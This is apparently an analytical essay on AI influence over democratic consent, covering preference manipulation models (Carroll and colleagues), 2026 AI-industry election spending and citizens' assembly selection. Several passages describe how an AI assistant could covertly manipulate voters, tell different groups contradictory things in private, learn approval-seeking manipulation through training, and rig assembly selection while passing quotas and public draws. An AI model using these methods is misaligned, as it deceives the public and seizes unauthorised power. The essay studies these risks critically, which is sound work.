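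The test fails when the influence has also shaped the standards by which people judge it. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was raised to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Friedman used the example against the theory that people are autonomous when their deeper desires endorse their immediate ones, but it is also a problem for Christman, because the wife might approve of her upbringing if she thought about it. Christman requires that nothing distort her reflection, but this leaves open which influences distort it. People who have relied on the assistant for years might likewise be delighted to hear how much it has taught them. The test can also be too strict. A man may be embarrassed to learn that he first became a socialist to impress a girl, even if he has good reasons for being one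 thirty years later.

Christman's test gives a separate answer for each person, so it is hard to apply to a vote. If the charter passed by 51 to 50, a single yes voter who would disown her opinion would be enough to eliminate the majority. To find out, someone would have to tell all 51 yes voters the full history of their views and trust them to say honestly how they felt about it.

**An interested party.** The assistant's developer stands to gain authority from the charter, which is a reason for suspicion, as Rossi's comparison with a scholar who referees her own paper explains. But people with a stake in a question are often right about it. The suffragettes had an obvious interest in votes for women, and that gave a man they persuaded no reason to distrust his new opinion. Influence from someone with no stake can also be harmful. If a volunteer with nothing to gain from the charter hypnotised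 the members for fun, their votes would be worthless.

One mark of objectionable influence is that it has no rival. When most people hear about the charter from one assistant and no one else has a comparable audience, a false or lopsided claim can go uncorrected for a year. This mark identifies that problem well. But parents who learn from a health service that measles is dangerous may never hear a competent argument on the other side, and their wish to vaccinate is not suspect. Rivals may also help less than expected. Two developers could compete fiercely over whose assistant gets the welfare contract while both assistants tell people that automated decisions are fairer.

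Of these marks, covert influence and the lack of a rival damage people's choices, because they make mistakes hard to correct. A member has no reason to look for what her briefing left out, and nobody else is likely to tell her. An interested source is a reason to look more carefully, but the interest itself doesn't damage anyone's choice. On this account, schools and constitutions are acceptable to the extent that people can find out what they taught and hear someone contradict it. Some schools would fail this test, which is reasonable, since a state that taught children only good things about itself and jailed its critics would have a poor claim to their later consent.

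### Influence that nobody intended

An assistant's influence can be manipulation even if it picked up its slant in training and nobody wanted it there. Nobody set out to change the preferences of Elster's fox, yet Elster still thinks they are a bad guide to what the fox should have. Whether a member's support would survive the truth doesn't depend on whether an omission was accidental or deliberate, and an unplanned claim is no easier for a rival to answer.

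Intention makes some difference. A campaigner who meets resistance tries another approach, whereas an accidental slant may not change and can even work against the developer. Deliberate influence is therefore more likely to decide a close vote. But training can blur this contrast. If a developer rewards a system for answers that users like, and users like answers that make the system sound trustworthy, the system may become better at winning trust even though no one asked for that. Intention also affects blame. Once a developer's staff have measured the slant and decided to leave it in place before the vote, the developer can no longer call it an accident.

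### The AI industry's own campaign

Firms regularly campaign in elections over how the state should regulate them, and people still treat the results as binding. The AI industry did this on a large scale in the November 2026 US midterms. It spent mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The two opposing networks both had money from people with a stake in the rules. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its backers included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy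 the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of an online tracker of political spending, mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic favours policies that would help its own business.

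The totals depend on who is counting and what they include. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own figures, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Stan cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* records $37.3 million in independent expenditures by that group alone, in 50 races. Some of the gap probably comes from spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertising for the winning candidate for governor of Florida. He later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

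The money had less effect than the industry hoped. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million in a New York Democratic primary to support or oppose Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though his side spent more, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent millions on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that anger about data centres helped the Democrats, while well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

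Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this pattern in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

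If the spending had worked and filled Congress with opponents of regulation, many people would have complained about money in politics, but few would have said that the new members had no right to vote on laws. An interested party's attempt to persuade voters is evidently not enough to void an election. The midterms also limited the damage because voters could see the adverts and ignore them, journalists could trace much of the money, and each network faced a well-funded opponent. These protections were incomplete, since one Leading the Future affiliate, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and need not disclose its donors.

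The comparison also has limits. Voters were choosing legislators who will face re-election, not giving permanent power to the companies that paid for the adverts. The ballot measures on data centres are closer to a ratification vote, because people voted on a particular question in each. The industry's defeats are weak evidence of what an assistant could do, since these networks relied on ordinary campaign spending rather than long conversations between voters and an AI system.

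### Could an AI system's influence be different in kind?

Scale is the most obvious difference between an advert and an assistant, but it matters more that so many voters would be getting advice from the same source. Television also reached nearly everybody, so scale on its own is a difference of degree. The assembly of 101 illustrates the effect of a shared source. If each member independently has a 40% chance of voting yes, a majority turns up, as before, about one time in fifty. If each member then gets a different adviser, and half the advisers, at random, raise their member's chance by 12 points while the other half lower it by 12, the chance of a majority is still about one in fifty, because the pushes are independent and cancel out on average. But if a single adviser raises everyone's chance by 12 points, from 40% to 52%, the chance of a majority rises to about two in three. Each member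 is pushed no harder than before, but all the pushes go the same way.

Schools and national broadcasters can also push a whole population in one direction, but their lessons and programmes are public, so critics can quote them. An assistant's conversations are private. It could tell a pensioner that the charter will protect her benefits and a taxpayer that the charter will cut the welfare bill, and neither would hear what it told the other. A rival campaign cannot rebut claims it has never seen, and even the developer may not know what its system has been telling people about the charter unless it checks. Party canvassers also talk to people privately, but there are many of them, they work for different parties, and some of them tell others what they have been saying.

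Dependence on the AI makes its influence harder to escape. A voter can switch off a political advert and lose nothing, but she can't so easily stop using an assistant she relies on for her work, her tax return and her mother's prescriptions. Its success with the tax return also gives her some reason to believe what it tells her about the charter. People trust doctors and accountants in much the same way, but most people don't share one accountant with the rest of the electorate, and their accountant isn't asking for power over them.

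Each of these features has a precedent, and none of them alone makes an AI system's influence different in kind, but a precedent for the combination is harder to find. If most voters depend on a single adviser that talks to each of them in private and stands to gain from the vote, its influence could be both covert and unanswerable even if it hides nothing in the usual sense. If people used several assistants with different leanings, or if outsiders could examine what the assistant had said about the charter, its influence would be much more like that of a newspaper with strong opinions. Pointing out that everything shapes preferences would then be a good defence of the vote.

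## Should the people's judgement before or after the influence decide?

When an assembly opposes a charter in January and endorses it in December, either judgement could decide. Always following the January judgement would mean the members could never revise their decision, but always following the December one would let an assistant obtain any approval it is persuasive enough to produce.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for one person and her AI assistant in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells the assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it disobeys one of her instructions. It may also have caused her change of mind by soothing the worries that led her to give the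 first instruction.

### A model in which the judge changes

Computer scientists often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action that moves the world from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for.

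Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change too. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person, which include her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
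- Rθ is a reward function for each cognitive state θ in Θ. It scores every step as a person in that state would score it.

The system's actions can therefore change θ, which determines how the person scores those actions. Each reward function also covers what happens while the person is in a different state. For example, while Alice is on her diet, she has a firm opinion about the fast food she will later want.

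A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the person's own judgement in every cognitive state they could reach. Formally, let Vθ(π) be the expected total of Rθ over the horizon when the system follows policy π. The situation is ambiguous if no single π maximises Vθ(π) for every θ in Θ.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. The best policy is never to influence him by natural Bob's scores and always to influence him by the conspiracy theorist's, so it is ambiguous which policy is best.

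Suppose the system maximises Bob's approval as he gives it. If it influences him at every step, it earns −100 once and +100 at each later step, which comes to 100H − 200 over a horizon of H steps. If it leaves him alone, it earns 10H. Over two steps, it earns 0 by influencing him and 20 by leaving him alone. Over three steps, it earns 100 by influencing him and 30 by leaving him alone. The system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

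### One charter, three verdicts

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a group whose combined preferences change. Suppose a country can try out a charter for a month at a time, and the assembly starts out opposed. During each trial month the assistant explains its decisions so persuasively that the assembly supports the charter by the next month. If the trial stops, the opposition returns just as quickly. With Bob's numbers, an opposed assembly scores a month under the charter at −100 and a month without it at +10, while a supportive assembly scores them at +100 and −100. The totals for a year depend on which assembly does the scoring:

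| Judgement that counts | Charter all year | No charter |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly's at the start | −1,200 | 120 |
| The assembly's in each month | 1,000 | 120 |
| The assembly's at the end | 1,200 | 120 |

Counting only the initial judgement protects the assembly from persuasion during the year, but it holds the members to whatever they thought when the year began. If the assistant had already won them over by then, the totals would be 1,200 with the charter and −1,200 without it. If the members later turned against the charter, the best policy under this rule would be to persuade them to support it again. Asking them again periodically may not help, because people who have settled into a view may repeat it.

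Deciding by people's initial judgement can even require influence that they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would be miserable. If only his original ambition counts, the assistant's best policy is to make him a poet and keep him writing poetry.

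Counting the judgement in each month seems more democratic, since the people living through a month score it, but it adds up scores from different states as if they were on the same scale. A defender could reply that if the numbers are right, the supportive assembly gains more than the opposed one lost. Carroll and colleagues answer that the numbers might not be stable. If the January members understood how the sum worked, they could raise their objection from −100 to −2,000 and block the charter. The later supporters could then raise their own scores, and so on without end.

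The same rule can override a preference that never changes. In another example from the paper, a person in one state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the other state she scores them at 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in either state, but the influence keeps her in the one where she scores both options higher. The system therefore influences her at every step except the last. An assistant that put a whole country in a good mood could similarly get high approval for conduct the country disliked.

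The argument for counting the final judgement is that people usually know more afterwards. By December, the members will have seen the charter at work. But the rule ignores how they reached their final view, so influence can win approval just by persuading them. It favours influencing Bob even over a single step, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores the influence at +100, whereas natural Bob would have scored restraint at only +10.

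Developers already use something like these rules, often without having chosen one. Carroll and colleagues compare the month-by-month rule to the training of some recommender systems, which learn to maximise clicks over time. They compare the final-judgement rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a language model towards the answers people prefer. People judge the answers after reading them, so they can prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides something from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

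### Five more rules

Carroll and colleagues consider eight rules altogether. The other five are attempts to limit influence or to judge it from a safer standpoint:

- **Natural shifts:** count the judgements people would have made if the system had done nothing. This lets people's views develop, but no further than they would have developed without the system.
- **Constrained real-time reward:** count the judgement at each moment, but forbid any policy that changes the course people's views would otherwise have taken. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy that remains is to do nothing.
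- **Myopic reward:** maximise approval of the next step only. A system can still serve clickbait under this rule, because the click comes now and the loss of trust comes later.
- **Privileged reward:** choose one cognitive state, perhaps a calm and well-informed one, and let it judge everything. Somebody has to choose the state, which is the matter in dispute.
- **ParetoUD:** allow a policy only if every state people could reach scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, choose one that no other can improve on for some state without being worse for another.

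The 40% in the case of the 101 is a natural-shifts judgement. In practice, it may be hard to say what doing nothing means for an assistant that most adults consult every day. If it refuses to discuss the charter, its users may conclude that the subject is dangerous or dull.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the rules that permit any influence. The paper's example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either choice. A charter that the January members think is worse than the present arrangement fails this test, however much the December members like it. A charter that sped up welfare payments and kept every right of appeal might pass.

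Even that is uncertain, because disapproval in any reachable state is a veto. A sufficiently persuasive assistant could presumably talk an assembly into hating quicker payments. The more states an assistant can talk people into, the less the rule allows.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that it often forbids any action. Their evidence is a few tiny invented examples, which can show that a rule can fail but not how often it would. They also admit that they relied on their own judgement of which influence is undesirable.

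### Why the numbers cannot separate teaching from manipulation

One of the paper's appendices gives a reason to doubt that any rule based only on approval scores could work, including any beyond these eight. In its example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100, or leave her alone, which she scores at +10. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired again.

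The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the system that showed Bob conspiracy theories. But a rule based only on actions, transitions and scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

The same is true of an assembly. A civics teacher might win over hostile members by showing them how often officials wrongly refuse benefits, while an assistant might do so by not mentioning the loss of the right to appeal. A chart of the members' approval over the year could look the same in both cases.

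One could reply that the model leaves out something important, such as whether the claims were true, and that adding it would separate the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. Approval would also no longer settle the matter by itself, because someone would first have to decide which facts about the influence are relevant, such as whether it was covert or unopposed, and how much each one counts.

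### Approval after the fact

Retrospective endorsement is a person's approval of an influence, or of its results, after it has changed her. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul made it central to a 2019 test for nudges, which institutions use to steer people's decisions. As Carroll and colleagues report the test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off, "as judged by themselves" afterwards.

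The test respects people's own opinions of their lives, and it works well for a nudge that doesn't change their values. If a canteen puts the fruit at eye level and a customer is later glad that she ate less cake, there is little reason to doubt her. But the test is circular when the influence may have changed the standards she judges by. Her approval is meant to show that the influence was legitimate, but it can be trusted only if the influence was legitimate. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised this problem in 2022 and proposed requiring people to think the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD's requirement as a generalisation of his idea.

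Pettigrew's requirement is less rigid than it sounds, because the judgement it relies on gives some weight to what the person values at other times. In January, a member might dislike the charter but accept that her December opinion should carry some weight. If she gives it none, she can still block any change of mind, including one that comes from learning the truth.

The January judgement is more useful if it is about the influence than if it is about the charter. Before the assembly starts work, its members could say who should brief them, what the briefings must include, and whether they will accept the view they hold at the end. A member who opposes the charter could sensibly agree to accept her later view. She would then have authorised any change of mind, if the assistant kept to the terms. This is harder if the members have relied on the assistant for years, since it may already have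 shaped what they think a fair briefing looks like.

Later judgement, however much it improves, also can't supply consent retroactively. If a man signs his friend up for a choir without asking her and she turns out to love it, she may happily pay the next term's fee. Her payment commits her to the next term, but it doesn't mean he had the right to sign her up for the first. Similarly, a public that comes to like a charter can authorise it from then on with a new vote. Its approval alone is only an attitude and doesn't authorise the charter, nor does it turn an earlier vote that failed as consent into a valid one.

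Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD is too conservative because it would often recommend inaction. They argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, so developers should govern the course of the change rather than try to prevent it. They sketch a system that tries to improve people's well-being within limits, which they call meta-preferences, on how it may change people. One limit is on conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. Another is on how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, judged from her final state.

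That second limit relies on the same standpoint as the final-judgement rule, so an assistant that can talk people out of their regrets will satisfy it. It is still safer as a limit than as a goal, because regret that survives months of persuasion is much better evidence than a lack of regret. Protection against manipulation has to come from the other limits Kanwal and Tran call for, such as keeping people's beliefs grounded in evidence.

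Their model also separates beliefs from preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine in a single cognitive state. This separation helps in choosing between the January and December judgements. If a member changed her mind because she learned a true fact about the backlog in welfare claims, her later judgement is better informed, which is a good reason to prefer it. If her beliefs are the same but she has stopped caring about the right to appeal, the passage of time is no reason to prefer her later view.

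### Changes of mind without a persuader

People sometimes give different answers on different days even when nobody has tried to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answers to the same choice about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary more or less at random.

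Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average, or none of these. They think it depends on whether the person has reconsidered or is merely tired or distracted. Their study cannot show how stable people's votes on a charter would be, since choosing between two patients is a different sort of question and many participants dropped out before the third session. But it suggests that a critic should not blame the assistant for every change between January and December.

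Random changes are still a poor explanation for a majority in the assembly of 101. Suppose 40% of the public would normally vote yes, and each person gives the opposite of their usual answer 20% of the time. On any given day, 44% would vote yes, because there are more opponents than supporters to switch sides. An assembly chosen by fair lottery would then have a yes majority about one time in nine, compared with one in fifty if everyone gave their usual answer. Random changes of this kind move the expected result towards an even split but cannot move it past that point.

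### Would repeated votes reduce the incentive to influence people?

If neither judgement is reliable alone, a country could ask voters repeatedly, for example by letting a charter lapse unless they renew it. This gives people a chance to correct a mistake. It can also increase or reduce what a developer gains by influencing them.

Suppose a charter is worth 10 a year to the developer for twelve years, and voters would reject it without a campaign. A shallow campaign costs 40 and wears off after one vote. A deep campaign costs 70 and changes people's views for all twelve years. If there is one vote for the entire period, winning it is worth 120, so the developer chooses the shallow campaign, which makes a profit of 80, over the deep one, which makes 50. If there is a vote every three years, each win is worth only 30, so a shallow campaign loses 10 every time, while the deep campaign still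 makes 50.

In this invented case, repeated votes remove the incentive for influence that fades, but the developer still has a reason to change people more permanently. The votes would stop all influence only if a deep campaign cost more than 120. The charter may also make later campaigns cheaper, because once the assistant decides welfare claims, it has a reason to talk to every claimant and explain why its decision was right.

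Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple cases with no randomness, in which the person can be in one of two cognitive states and influence is irreversible. If the system can earn higher long-run average approval by influencing her than it could without doing so, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the approval she gives at the time will include the influence. A developer that needs to win vote after vote has a long horizon.

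But a longer planning horizon can also remove the incentive for some kinds of influence. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly because clickbait gets clicks but eventually loses viewers' trust. Similarly, a misleading briefing might help a charter win its first vote but lose the second, after people have tried to appeal and found that they can't. This would require people to be disappointed before the second vote and to recognise the charter as the cause. The parent who accepts the assistant's explanation for a refused school place may never make that connection. Voters may also grow warier of the assistant with each campaign. This would be an example of what Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call "endogenous non-stationarity", in which deploying a system changes the responses it gets.

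A developer could try to remove the incentive by training the assistant to consider only its next answer. Carroll and colleagues show that this may not work if the developer scores each answer by a long-term measure and keeps retraining the system on the results. Under fairly mild assumptions, a system that always picks the best-scoring answer will converge on the same behaviour as one that plans ahead. If the measure were public support for the charter, every poll between votes would help the assistant learn which answers increase that support, even if nobody had asked it to campaign.

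## What happens to consent when the AI selects the assembly?

An AI system that helps choose an assembly can get a charter approved without changing anyone's mind. If, in the case of the 101, the assistant only drew up the shortlist, the members who vote yes would also have voted yes a year earlier, so comparing their earlier and later judgements reveals no problem. Nobody has misled them, and each could honestly consent to the charter on her own behalf. But their votes may not be able to commit the rest of the country, where 60% would vote no.

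### How much tilt a majority needs

Suppose a share p of the public supports the charter, and a supporter is r times as likely as an opponent to get a seat. The expected share of seats that go to supporters, s, is

s = rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p).

If lots fill the 101 seats independently, the chance of a majority is the sum of the chances of seating exactly 51 supporters, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

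P(majority) = Σ C(101, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 101.

A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer and is easy to check by hand. In a fair lottery, s is 40%, so the assembly has 40.4 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. The cut-off for a majority, 50.5, is 2.05 standard deviations above the average, so supporters get a majority about 2% of the time. If supporters are twice as likely to get a seat, s is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 57%. The average rises to 57.7, the cut-off is now 1.45 standard deviations below it, and the chance of a majority is about 93%.

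| Supporter's chance of a seat, relative to an opponent's | Expected share of supporters | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40% | 2% |
| 1.25 times | 45% | 18% |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 57% | 93% |
| Three times | 67% | Over 99.9% |

Enlarging the assembly doesn't protect against biased selection, because adding members reduces the role of luck without changing the bias. With 1,001 members, a fair lottery would produce a majority less than once in a billion draws, but a twofold tilt would produce one almost every time.

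Influence over selection leaves evidence. A year of persuasion moves the polls along with the assembly, whereas a tilted shortlist changes the assembly but leaves public support at 40%, which polls can measure. The most revealing comparison is between the public and the members on the day they arrive, before any debate. With public support at 40%, a fair lottery would seat 57 or more supporters fewer than one time in a thousand.

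### Why the tilt breaks the public's consent

The votes of 101 people can commit millions only because the public agreed beforehand to let a fairly run assembly decide. Suppose a woman selling her house agrees to accept whatever price an independent valuer sets, and the buyer secretly arranges for her to get a valuer who is honest but always values low. The valuer believes in his figure and nobody has pressured him, but the seller isn't bound by it, because she never agreed to let the buyer choose the valuer. Likewise, the members of the tilted assembly genuinely consent, but the public did not authorise this group to consent on its behalf.

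This argument is simpler than the case against persuasion because it doesn't depend on any theory of how people should form their preferences. One objection is that no assembly matches the public exactly. People with free time and a degree volunteer more often, and if every mismatch cancelled the public's authorisation, no assembly could bind anyone. But people who agree to be bound by an assembly can be expected to know that its members are volunteers, while they have no reason to expect that the system seeking new powers will draw up the shortlist.

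The case is harder when the assistant tilts the assembly by accident. If it favoured supporters only because they wrote longer answers on the application form, nobody cheated. But the seller's agreement would still not cover a valuer picked by the buyer's software, even if the software chose someone who gives low valuations by mistake. Likewise, the public agreed to a fair way of choosing the assembly and didn't get one, whatever anyone intended.

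### Can a people choose itself?

A defender of the assistant could reply that somebody always has to choose the voters, and that nobody can do it democratically. The American political theorist Frederick Whelan described this as the boundary problem in a 1983 essay. A democratic group settles its disputes by voting, but it cannot vote on who belongs to it without first deciding who may take part in that vote, and a preliminary vote would raise the same problem. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem on its own and has to take historical boundaries as given.

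A popular answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this can be circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He therefore argued for including everyone who could be affected by any possible decision, and accepted that this might give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything.

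Rousseau found a related circle in the founding of a state. In *The Social Contract* (1762), book II, chapter 7, he says that a new people would need public spirit to choose good institutions, but that public spirit comes from living under them. His solution is a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who designs the institutions and wins people over to them, if necessary by claiming that the gods approve.

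Rousseau denies the lawgiver any power to rule or to enact the laws. He thinks a lawgiver who also ruled would make laws that served his own passions. He notes that Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and that many Greek cities had foreigners write theirs. The people must still approve the laws in a free vote. An assistant that picks the voters on a charter that would give it new powers is in the position Rousseau wanted to prevent.

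The boundary problem doesn't justify the shortlist either. It shows that some selection has to happen without a prior vote, but not that the party that stands to gain should do the selecting. The country of the 101 also has an undisputed electorate. The assistant only had to help sample it, and a lottery could have done that without favouring either side.

The problem is more serious when there is no electorate to start from. An AI system may have users in dozens of countries, and a developer that wants the public's approval must first decide who the public is. Registered users are a convenient choice. Suppose that 80% of the adults in the country use the assistant, and that 45% of users and 20% of non-users support the charter, so that 40% of all adults support it. A fair lottery among users alone would produce a majority for the charter about 16% of the time, compared with 2% for a lottery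 among all adults, even though the developer picked no one and could give a respectable reason for the rule. The rule is too narrow by Goodin's standard, because the charter affects welfare claimants who have never opened the app.

### How organisers draw an assembly

Sortition, the selection of members by lot, usually involves more than a single random draw. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2–5% accept. This pool of volunteers has too many people from some groups, such as college graduates, so the organisers set quotas. For instance, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women. A selection algorithm then picks a panel from the pool that meets all the quotas.

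Many different panels can usually meet the quotas, and the selection algorithm determines how likely each one is. An older algorithm, Legacy, filled the seats one at a time and gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' replacement, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In ten real assemblies, the unluckiest volunteer's chance under Leximin was between 26% and 65% of what it would have been in a lottery without quotas.

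An example from the same paper shows how much freedom quotas leave in choosing a panel. The organisers need three people from a pool of five: Alice and Ciara (young women), Dan (a young man), Bob (an old man) and Ella (an old woman). The panel must include two young people and one old person, with at least one man and one woman. Five panels meet these quotas. Suppose Dan and Ella, 40% of the pool, support a charter. The table adds a third method, which makes every valid panel equally likely.

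| Valid panel | Supporters | Legacy | Leximin | Equal chance for every panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Alice, Bob, Dan | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| Bob, Ciara, Dan | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| **Chance of a majority for the charter** | | **1/3** | **1/2** | **2/5** |

The charter does best under Leximin because that algorithm raises Ella's chance of a seat from a third to a half, for reasons of fairness unrelated to the charter. A system that could choose any valid panel would get its majority every time.

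### Tilting the result while meeting every quota

Quotas constrain only the features they name. If 40% of young women, 40% of older men and 40% of every other group support the charter, someone can fill each group's seats mostly with supporters and still produce an assembly whose demographics match the country's. Doing this requires knowing or guessing who the supporters are. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026), an essay on petitions and referendums, argues that AI can already combine voter rolls, shopping habits and social media activity to find the people most likely to back a cause. The essay is a warning and reports no test on assemblies. But an assistant that most adults talk to every day would have far more information about them.

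Bias can begin with the invitations. In countries such as Germany, municipalities hold people's contact details, so organisers must first choose a limited number of cities. Gölz, Maly and colleagues try to make this choice fair in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*. An AI system that advised on the choice could favour cities where people had been pleased with the assistant.

Low acceptance rates make the next step especially easy to influence. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 support the charter and 6,000 oppose it. If 4% of the supporters and 2% of the opponents accept, the pool contains 160 supporters and 120 opponents. A gap of two percentage points in acceptance rates has made supporters 57% of the pool, the same share as with a twofold tilt in the seats. The assistant could cause this gap by helping supporters arrange childcare for the assembly's weekends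 and mentioning to opponents how long the sessions are. The gap could also arise without any effort by the assistant, if people who like it are more willing to spend four weekends discussing it.

Volunteers report their own age, education and other features, and they may lie. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, found that Leximin is highly vulnerable to such lies. The algorithm raises the lowest selection chances as far as it can, so a volunteer who claims a combination of features that the panel badly needs can sometimes make her selection certain. The assistant could tell supporters which features are scarce. A quota on attitudes to AI would be a weak defence because it would also rely on self-reports, so supporters could take the sceptics' seats by claiming to be sceptics.

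*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes an algorithm called Goldilocks that penalises both very high and very low chances of selection. If c volunteers in a pool of n conspire to lie about their features, none of them can raise her chance of selection by more than about a constant times √c ÷ n, provided the pool includes many people with each combination of features. A larger pool therefore makes lying less worthwhile. This protection doesn't help if the pool is already tilted towards supporters and they all tell the truth.

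People also drop out after the draw, and organisers replace them with alternates. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) observe in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* that existing selection methods ignore how organisers choose alternates. A supporter may replace an opponent who matches her on every quota.

The least visible method gives every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If 400 of 1,000 volunteers support the charter, with the same level of support in every quota group, an organiser could seat 51 supporters and 50 opponents 79.2% of the time, and 101 opponents the rest of the time. Each supporter's chance of a seat would be 0.792 × 51 ÷ 400, or 10.1%. Each opponent's would be (0.792 × 50 + 0.208 × 101) ÷ 600, which is also 10.1%. Concentrating supporters in the panels where they have a majority keeps their average number at 40.4, as in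 a fair lottery, but raises their chance of a majority from 2% to 79%.

A public draw would not expose this rigging. Some organisers publish an anonymised list of about 1,000 panels and then pick one in a live lottery, a method that Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) developed so that people could observe the selection. Any volunteer can work out her chance of being chosen by counting the panels she is on. With the rigged list, every volunteer would be on about 101 of the 1,000 panels, as she should be, and the lottery itself would be fair, but about 792 of the panels would still have a majority for the charter.

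de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, close this gap with an algorithm that makes every valid panel equally likely, like the last column of the table above. Once the pool and the quotas are settled, the organiser has no further choices to make. Their main concern is accidental distortion. Leximin and Goldilocks, as organisers usually run them, draw from a fairly small set of panels. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one feature, such as age, and ran these algorithms on real data, some groups had no chance at all of ending up with the right number of seats. An attitude to AI that no quota protects could presumably fare the same way.

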